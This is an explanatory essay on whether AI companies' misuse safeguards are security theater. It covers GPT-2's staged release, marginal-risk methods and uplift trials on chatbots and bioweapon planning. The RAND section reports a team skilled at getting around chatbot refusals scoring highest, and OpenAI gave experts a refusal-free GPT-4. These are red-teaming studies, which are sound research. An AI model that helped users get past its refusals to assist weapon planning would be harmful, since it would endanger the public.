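# Is AI safety work security theater? The case that catastrophic-misuse warnings are hype, and the replies

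## What does it mean to call AI safety work security theater?

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. The term came from arguments about airports and office buildings, and critics now apply it to artificial intelligence. They use it to describe AI companies' efforts to keep people from using large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code) for mass harm, chiefly through biological weapons and hacking. Some critics think the companies have made up the danger, or nearly so, while others think the danger is real but the protections are too weak. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from both groups using the same phrase.

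TechTarget's *What is security theater?* credits the term to Bruce Schneier, an American computer-security specialist who used it in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) applies it to measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports in the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Passengers saw armed soldiers, but the guns had no bullets.

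Strictly, the definition covers only measures that give no protection at all, so it excludes a lock that stops clumsy burglars but not skilled ones. The threat can be real. Schneier was writing about terrorists who had killed people, though he also argued that terrorism is rarer and harder to carry out than television suggests. He had a separate term for the exaggerated part, "movie-plot threat," meaning an overly specific attack scenario, such as terrorists with crop dusters, that frightens people more than data does. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* argues that a reassuring measure can do some good where people feel less safe than they are, because it brings the feeling closer to the facts.

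### The practices and their vocabulary

Before release, a large AI developer that worries about misuse typically tests its model for dangerous capabilities by giving it questions and tasks from fields such as virology or hacking. It brings in people to red-team the model, which means trying to make it do harm before a hostile user does. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters, often classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. It may also monitor accounts and ban suspicious users. Some developers release in stages, starting with a weaker version or a small group of users. Many also publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for which protections each capability requires. The level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required is called a capability threshold.

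The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces how this package became standard after 2019, as companies chose to secure and release their models rather than withhold them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares its version to the layered defences of aviation and nuclear power. It stacks the layers so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur", according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*. Much of the package is unavailable for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because a developer cannot ban someone who runs the model on a private machine.

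In this debate, misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm. OpenAI's definition is broader and includes censorship and surveillance as well as scams, but the dispute over security theater is mainly about the most serious cases.

A threat model is an explicit account of who would attack, by what steps, with what help from AI, and to what effect. Other people can check each part of it, which they can't do with a movie plot. Schneier divided a terrorist attack into planning, recruiting, funding, practising, executing and aftermath. A chatbot that makes the planning easier may leave the other stages as hard as before. In biology the hard part may be tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by handling real biological material in a wet lab.

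The remaining term, uplift, is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If students with a search engine answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and similar students with a chatbot answer 65, the uplift is five questions. Marginal risk uses the same comparison. It is the danger a model adds to what already exists.

### Four charges under one name

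Critics usually present the accusation of theater as a single claim, but it contains four charges: that the danger is inflated, that the safeguards do not work, that the policies do not bind the companies that publish them, and that the warnings benefit whoever issues them.

Sceptics of AI capability argue that the warnings exaggerate the danger. In *"AI safety" is AI hype*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) attacked a report commissioned by the US government that warned of AI-assisted biological, chemical and cyber attacks. She wrote that to accept the warning, one has to imagine that these systems are far more useful to an attacker than a web search or a trip to the library, which amounts to claiming that uplift is close to zero. Bender offered no measurement to support this, though the magazine article she was criticising gave none for her to answer. She also objected that talk of catastrophe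 distracts from existing harms, such as the taking of creative work and the exploitation of the workers who clean up the models' output.

Advocates of open models also argue that withholding a model is futile if other groups can soon rebuild it. They say withholding it stops no determined attacker and shuts out researchers who might have studied it.

Security engineers tend to ask whether a protection survives someone trying to get around it, so the charge that safeguards fail naturally comes from them. They disagree about the size of the danger. When the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American (*What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*) that a large share of cybersecurity professors thought it "pretty much what was expected".

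The sharpest complaints that safety policies do not bind companies come from inside the safety field. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of superhuman AI, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with that team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the 20% of computing power it had promised. The team did not work on misuse, so the episode is evidence about how OpenAI keeps safety promises in general, but not about any particular filter.

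Critics of several kinds suspect companies' motives for warning that their AI is dangerous. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (The Guardian, 2026), a researcher argued that investors who hear such a warning will conclude that the AI is powerful. A related term, criti-hype, refers to criticism or warnings that accept and spread a company's inflated account of its product.

Some of these charges can be true while others are false. A warning can benefit the company that issues it and still be accurate. Simon Willison, a software developer whom The Decoder quotes on Mythos, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but added that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case. Similarly, a policy can firmly bind a company to safeguards that fail.

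Some of the charges conflict. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Someone with his view can call a leaky filter theater because it is too weak for a real threat, while someone with Bender's view can call the same filter theater because there was no threat to guard against. If a careful experiment showed that a chatbot gives novices substantial help towards a weapon, the leaks would be alarming and the claim that the danger was invented would be wrong. If it showed no help at all, the leaks would hardly matter.

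The same critic may make both complaints. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, considers the alarms over dangerous models hype, but he also told Fortune that OpenAI's gradual rollouts are an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without properly isolating and testing it first. These views are consistent if he has different harms in mind, but a reader has to ask which harm he means each time.

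Of these charges, the claim that safeguards do not work fits Schneier's definition most closely. An unenforced policy also fits if the public takes comfort from it. An inflated warning has the opposite effect from security theater because it makes people feel less safe than they are. It is closer to what Schneier calls a movie-plot threat. But he did link the two, arguing that frightened people want something done and leaders respond with measures that look like protection. The most complete version of the case against AI companies similarly accuses them of raising fear and then selling reassurance.

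### GPT-2, the first public quarrel

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced a language model named GPT-2. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code, and publish only a much smaller version and a technical paper. It could imagine people using the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). None of these uses involved mass casualties, which limits what the case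 can teach about biological weapons.

The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. Many academics still thought the claims of danger were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan notes that the suspicion grew because selected news outlets got to try a demonstration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asked for release. In the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision and argued that AI research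 could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Over those nine months, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups and monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff built a rough but real threat model, which sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people with moderate programming skill who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers.

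The monitors found people on forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the team believed this was mostly because of the press coverage, and the talk had faded by mid-May. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. The monitors saw no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

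OpenAI also reported findings that point towards danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million parameters and 6.07 for the one with 355 million. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one, since it added little to what was already public. This is an argument from marginal risk, though the phrase became common in this debate only later.

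The finding of no misuse is weaker than it sounds because public forums reveal the least skilled attackers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with such models. The full GPT-2 was also not public while they watched, so the delay in releasing it could explain why they found no misuse. However, other groups had copied the model or built similar ones in the meantime, and larger ones were public by November.

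People on every side still cite the GPT-2 release. OpenAI now counts it as an instance of "outsized caution", which it attributes to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account in March 2025. He wrote that none of the caution rested on that belief and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for being cautious. He worried that OpenAI's new account sets a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

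In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus argues that GPT-2 was the first instance of a "Scare, hype, release" routine. He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, went on to Anthropic, which withheld Mythos seven years later. The overlap is real, but it would also exist if they had sincerely held the same worry in both years.

Clark (2024), one of those three, gives the most useful assessment in *Import AI 375*. He writes that every misuse on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less significant effects than he and his colleagues had expected. The most disruptive use was one nobody had listed: low-grade content produced for money. He suspects that the slow release provoked more copies than an open one would have. He also doubts that withholding the model longer could have worked,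 because by his rough and deliberately cautious figures, the cost of training such a model fell from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 five years later. His account supports advocates of open models, but he does not conclude that the fears were baseless. He faults the team for running too few experiments to justify them. The team had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, which gave the discussion some evidence, but had run no experiment to support the warning about impersonation.

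## How should the danger a model adds be measured?

The OpenAI team that warned about GPT-2 left some of its fears untested. Four years later, researchers studying chatbots and biological weapons tested the chatbot but not the alternatives to it. That omission gave critics their best theoretical argument, which is that only marginal risk counts. This argument makes Bender's point about web searches and libraries testable.

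### The missing search engine

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to see how far chatbots would help them plan a pandemic. From the answers the students got, the researchers concluded that such models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. Later that year Gopal and colleagues, an overlapping team with ties to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave people with some biology education two versions of an open-weight model, one altered so that it no longer refused. The participants found some, but not all, of the information on the researchers' checklist. Neither study had a control group attempting the same task with only a search engine.

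The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attacked both studies in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from late 2023. 1a3orn followed the biological citations in a well-regarded policy report on the dangers of open-weight models and found that a surprising number led back to the experiment with the students. The essay proposed two tests for any claim that a model adds danger. Under the "principle of substitution", the model must provide something that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Under the "blocker principle", the lack of it must be what stops people from building weapons. For an atomic bomb, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

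A researcher who co-wrote the second study replied beneath the essay and agreed that, without a search-engine control, the paper did not show that existing open models significantly raise the risk of bioterrorism. The researcher said that a control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one and decided against it. But the researcher stood by the claim about future models, arguing that critics were treating a chatbot as a store of facts when it is closer to a cheap expert who can tell a beginner how to check whether an experiment worked. The researcher also asked the sceptics whether they would bet on language models having roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

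1a3orn answered that nearly every question useful to a weapon-maker has an innocent version, and that closed models would still answer those versions if open models were banned. Another commenter asked what evidence there was that attackers lacked instruction rather than the means to make a weapon. The bet does not settle that question, because a model could greatly speed up drug research by helping people who already have laboratories and still do little for someone without one.

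Commenters more sympathetic to the warnings accepted that the experiments lacked controls, but thought 1a3orn was partly attacking a position nobody held. The policy report stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. Often one side was arguing about current models and the other about future ones.

### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a method from this complaint. The paper has 25 authors, some from Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that release open-weight models. Their method measures the marginal risk of open models against both closed models and older technology such as web search. It adapts threat modelling from computer security, and its six steps are easiest to understand from the grades they gave the study by Gopal and colleagues.

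An analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who would attack, with what resources, and how. Gopal and colleagues did this clearly, describing untrained individuals obtaining a pandemic pathogen. The analyst then estimates the existing risk, or how such a person might proceed without open models. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of this in Gopal and colleagues' study. Next, the analyst lists existing defences. The study covered a few, such as the small number of researchers with the right skills, but left out others, such as controls on buying materials.

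The analyst asks what the model adds only at the fourth step. Here the study did not compare the model with the internet. It also assumed that closed models were safer without examining how easily users get around their safeguards. The fifth step is to ask how hard it would be to defend against whatever the model adds, because defenders can respond and may use AI themselves. The study proposed legal liability and insurance but gave no evidence that either would work. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the study did not do this either.

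Kapoor and colleagues graded seven studies in this way, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The phishing study described cheap, personalised scam emails but barely addressed whether existing email filters would catch them. The disinformation study measured how much a propagandist would save on writing, though distributing the material probably costs more. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

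The team did find considerable marginal risk when they applied the method to sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict particular people and no good defence was available. For automated searches for software flaws, they found the marginal risk low, partly because defenders use the same tools. They made that second judgement in February 2024, two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos over its hacking ability. In a post accompanying the paper, Kapoor and colleagues called the Gopal study a "cautionary tale", but warned that minimal marginal risk today does not prove there will be none later.

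They also admit that the method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The verdict on biology in 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to biological weapons. Its thirteen authors included Kapoor, Bommasani and employees of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. The paper examined two threat models. In one, a chatbot helps an attacker find information and plan. In the other, specialised programs trained on biological data help an attacker design something new.

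Peppin and colleagues found four studies of chatbots: the one with the students, one by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants, one by OpenAI with 100, and a brief report by Anthropic on its model Claude 3. RAND and OpenAI compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. The next section discusses whether those comparisons could have detected a modest difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the sample size or fully reporting the statistics. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but Anthropic's report gives too little detail to support that claim. They also noted that three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so the evidence was less independent than it looked.

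Peppin and colleagues judged that the specialised programs still performed unreliably on known tasks, needed expert users, and depended on expensive, scattered data. They knew of no case of anyone using one to cause harm.

They concluded that information from "current, publicly available LLMs" does not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond that posed by internet access alone, and that biological harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate one. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain from intention to release instead of testing only a model's knowledge. They also called for better experiments with proper controls, and for more attention to models built for biology and less to general chatbots. They added that dismissing the danger outright "would be irresponsible".

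People who quote the paper as a refutation tend to omit that last remark and the paper's date, 2024. The models it names in those studies are GPT-4, its contemporaries and Claude 3. By August 2025, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI was classifying its own product, not measuring harm, but the 2024 verdict still can't be treated as a finding about later models.

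### From uplift to expected harm

Both papers ask for a comparison, but neither reduces it to a formula. A simple one is:

*added expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H + M × p₁ × H*

*N* is the number of attempts people would make in a year without the model, *p₀* is their chance of success without it, *p₁* is their chance with it, and *H* is the average harm from a success. *M* is the number of attempts people make only because the model exists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also first estimates each quantity for a world without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much the models change it.

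The formula shows why relative and absolute uplift can give opposite impressions. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%. The threefold relative uplift sounds alarming, while the absolute uplift of 0.02 percentage points sounds negligible. The danger also depends on how many people try and how many die when an attack succeeds. If 50 people a year try and a success kills a million, the model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one person tries every ten years and a success kills five, as the anthrax letters of 2001 did, the model adds about one expected death every ten thousand years.

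a rate at which few precautions would be worth their cost. How many people actually try is a question about past attacks, and the answer matters as much as anything an experiment can measure.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the formula to models that significantly help amateurs. It estimates that releasing such models openly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which it assumes killed around 30 million. It puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a probability about three times as high, or deadlier pandemics. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of slightly competent bioterrorists.

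The term for extra attempts, *M*, is the hardest to estimate. A paper that 1a3orn quotes suggests that if AI assistants make laboratory work look more achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. 1a3orn objected that online videos and free textbooks could create the same impression. Warnings might too, much as press coverage of GPT-2 led people on forums to discuss how to misuse it.

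### Seven steps in a row

The sceptics' best argument from this arithmetic is about *p₁*. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that an attacker has to get many things right in sequence. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. She concludes that even if a model helps with some of the steps, the odds "will remain extremely low". Her numbers are illustrative, not measured, but anyone can vary them.

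| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all seven | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.8% | 1 |
| 90% at one step, 50% at the other six | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| 70% at every step | 8.2% | more than 10 |

The second row supports Olvera. An attacker who gets excellent help with one step is still almost certain to fail, and even perfect help with that step could only double the chance of success. In the third row, however, moderate help with every step raises the chance of success more than tenfold, which does not support her. Her conclusion therefore depends on the help being limited to a few steps, and whether it is limited in this way is an empirical question about laboratory skill.

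The danger a model adds also depends on which step it helps with. Suppose an attack requires six easy steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one hard step with a 5% chance. The attacker then succeeds 2.7% of the time. A model that makes all six easy steps certain raises this only to 5%, but a model that raises the hard step to 50% raises it to 27%. This example illustrates 1a3orn's blocker principle, which can support either side of the debate, depending on what the hard step is and whether a model can help with it.

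Multiplying the probabilities of the steps together also assumes that the steps are independent, but a person who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at every step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, yet about 24% of attackers finish, nearly all of them skilled. Olvera accepts that experts do much better within their specialties. If a model mostly gave people general competence, such as the ability to work out what went wrong, it would help at many steps at once.

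Retries change the calculation. An attacker who can try each step three times turns a 50% chance into 87.5%, and completes the whole chain 39% of the time without AI. If AI raises the chance to 70% per attempt, the figure is 83%. Retries therefore shrink the relative uplift from more than tenfold to about double, but increase the absolute uplift to over 40 percentage points. Olvera fairly replies that retries are difficult in secret. Biological materials spoil, testing takes time and exposes the person doing it, and someone hiding a laboratory cannot call a technician when a machine breaks. Her argument is strongest when it rests on these difficulties, because the multiplication alone proves much less than it seems to.

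### Less safe than what?

Every figure for uplift also depends on *p₀*, the chance of success without the model. "Without the model" can mean a world with no modern AI, or today's world with every other model still available. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen call these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. They found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

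Measuring each model only against the one before it can hide a large total increase in danger. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.8%, and each new model raises it by a fifth over the previous model. The first release adds less than 0.2 of a percentage point, and none of the first ten adds as much as one point, so each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. Yet after ten releases the chance is nearly 5%, about six times where it began.

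Many people have raised this objection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "boiling frog" problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep" and treats it as an open question, because a baseline fixed in the past could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, makes the moral point by imagining a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that discovering an equally careless laboratory down the road would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

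Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that by October 2025 at least six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned that this would add little to the total danger. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they replied that for misuse this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubted the first two conditions and thought the last unlikely to hold.

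Kapoor and colleagues wrote before most of these objections, but their paper partly answers them. It lets the analyst choose the baseline, which can be older technology, closed models, or a hypothetical alternative such as a restricted release. Its fifth step also considers defences, and the *International AI Safety Report* similarly notes that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. That is true, but somebody has to build those defences, and comparing a model with last year's does not show a developer whether anyone has.

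The post-AI baseline also has a legitimate use in deciding whether to release a particular model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared it with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. If those models already give an attacker the same help, withholding one more changes little. But this comparison doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI as a whole has made the world. That requires comparing the effect of all these models together with a world before they existed.

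Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they have used, which would take almost no effort. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that even a good comparison made at release can go out of date, because users can keep altering an open-weight model and removing its protections.

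## Do chatbots tell an attacker more than a search engine does?

The simplest reason to doubt the warnings about chatbots is that developers train them largely on text from the internet, so most of what a chatbot can tell an attacker about dangerous biology has already been published. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made this argument in early 2024 in *AI Biorisk*, an essay against regulating AI models as a way to prevent biological attacks. He doubted that a language model alone would help an attacker much "beyond what already exists on the Internet", because he didn't expect a system trained on public text to produce new scientific insights. He accepted that AI could speed up some steps in making a weapon, but saw little reason to think it would make the whole process radically simpler. He also thought that anyone with the skill and equipment to make a new weapon probably wouldn't need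 AI.

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI researchers testing the company's own model wrote that online resources "have more dangerous content than we realized". They noted that bioterrorism was nonetheless rare, and suspected that attackers were limited by something other than information, such as access to a laboratory.

Ball's argument shows that a chatbot holds little that is new, but people might still do better with one. A law library contains most of what a lawyer knows, yet people do better in court with a lawyer. OpenAI's researchers likewise separate "increased novelty" (help with inventing new threats) from "increased access" (help with finding and using what is already known). Experiments can test whether chatbots increase access by giving some people a chatbot and others only the internet. In most of these experiments,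 participants answer questions or write plans, and nobody handles biological material.

### Twelve attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the earliest such comparison that OpenAI knew of. The researchers, at RAND, asked teams of three to play attackers and plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, with roles that included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others had the internet and a chatbot, identified only as "LLM A" or "LLM B". Each of the 12 main teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Most teams included somebody with experience in biology and somebody used to language models.

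Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 to 9, with 7 or more counting as satisfactory. RAND combined the biology and operations grades by taking the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that is strong in one area and weak in the other. One team earned 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

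| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly below the internet-only teams. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (a p-value of 0.64, where researchers usually want less than 0.05). No plan was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

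Twelve plans is a very small sample. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The average plan would have had to gain about 3.5 points to be satisfactory, so the trial is decent evidence that these chatbots did not turn poor plans into good ones, though it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

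Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams to the third scenario, all with chatbots. Two of them had little knowledge of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Mouton and colleagues examined the chat logs and attributed the team's strength in biology to diligent reading of scientific papers, which fits Ball's view. The score is also generous, because fewer experts graded this plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

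LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and one team using it gave up and went back to Google. These teams used the model with its safeguards on, so their results are weak evidence of how it would have answered someone who got past those safeguards.

### Does "not significant" mean "no effect"?

On 31 January 2024, about a week after RAND's report, OpenAI published its own trial. It had recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The non-experts used the ordinary version of GPT-4, while the experts used one that did not refuse dangerous questions.

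Each participant completed five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Specialists from the contractor Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that chatbots write at length and that people searching the web don't always record every detail they find. Neither group finished the tasks faster with the model.

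None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and acknowledged that with 100 participants their trial could detect only very large effects. Some readers, however, took the two trials together as proof that chatbots had no effect.

The dispute is partly about a statistical correction. A researcher who makes many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.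 It did not say whether this held for students as well as experts. The correction is good practice when the main worry is a false discovery, but this trial was meant as an early warning, and OpenAI's researchers pointed out that in such a trial a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the score differences in both trials could have been statistically significant with many more participants. That is true, but it supports the warnings only in OpenAI's case. In RAND's trial, plans made with chatbots scored lower, so a larger trial with the same averages would have shown that chatbots made the plans worse. Walsh also doubted that a single score captures enough, since two plans can fail for quite different reasons.

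The trials therefore do not rule out a gain for experts of nearly one point on the ten-point scale, and nobody knew whether a gain of that size mattered. OpenAI tried treating a score of 8 or more as a sign of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers admitted that they did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

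### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025 the models had improved, and researchers at SecureBio had built a harder exam, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong, which textbooks cover badly. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists took portions of it and averaged 22%. The best model at the time outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialties. Later models scored between 55% and 61%.

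Virologists can average 22% on this test and still be right about most individual statements, because each question lists several statements and earns a mark only if the candidate picks out every true one. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time. The experts could look things up, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues.

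Even so, the scores weaken the argument from public text, because experts with an internet connection should have found more of the answers if they were easy to find. But the test compared experts with models. It did not measure how well a beginner does with a chatbot, which is the case the threat model describes.

### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on that exam and seven other sets of biology tasks. Ten of them, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered short questions over two months, alternating between using chatbots and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, either with or without chatbots. Most of this group did just one task. Participants with chatbots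 could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025.

Novices with chatbots got a little over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as many. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' right answers divided by wrong ones. The effect is large, and the confidence interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

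On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with chatbots. Ticking boxes at random would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time, so the novices without chatbots scored close to what guessing would give. Both groups could reach the same public text. For questions like these, a beginner could not necessarily find an answer even when it was based on published material.

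The novices with chatbots also beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On a test about handling human pathogens, they scored 41.3% and the experts scored 31.0%. But the comparison favors the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question on such tests, several times as long as the experts had.

On one long virology task, the advantage disappeared. People with chatbots scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of a chatbot's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source, and the advantage shrinks once someone has it. But this is weak evidence at best, because only 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally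 left out part of the instructions.

Chatbots working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues infer that people were not getting the best out of the models, and participants who deferred more to the chatbot tended to score higher. About 80% of the participants with chatbots had asked them for direct answers to key questions. So the trial largely measured how well the models do in exams, minus whatever the novices lost by ignoring or misusing them. An attacker who wants a correct answer may not care whether he understands it, until he meets a problem he cannot describe to a chatbot.

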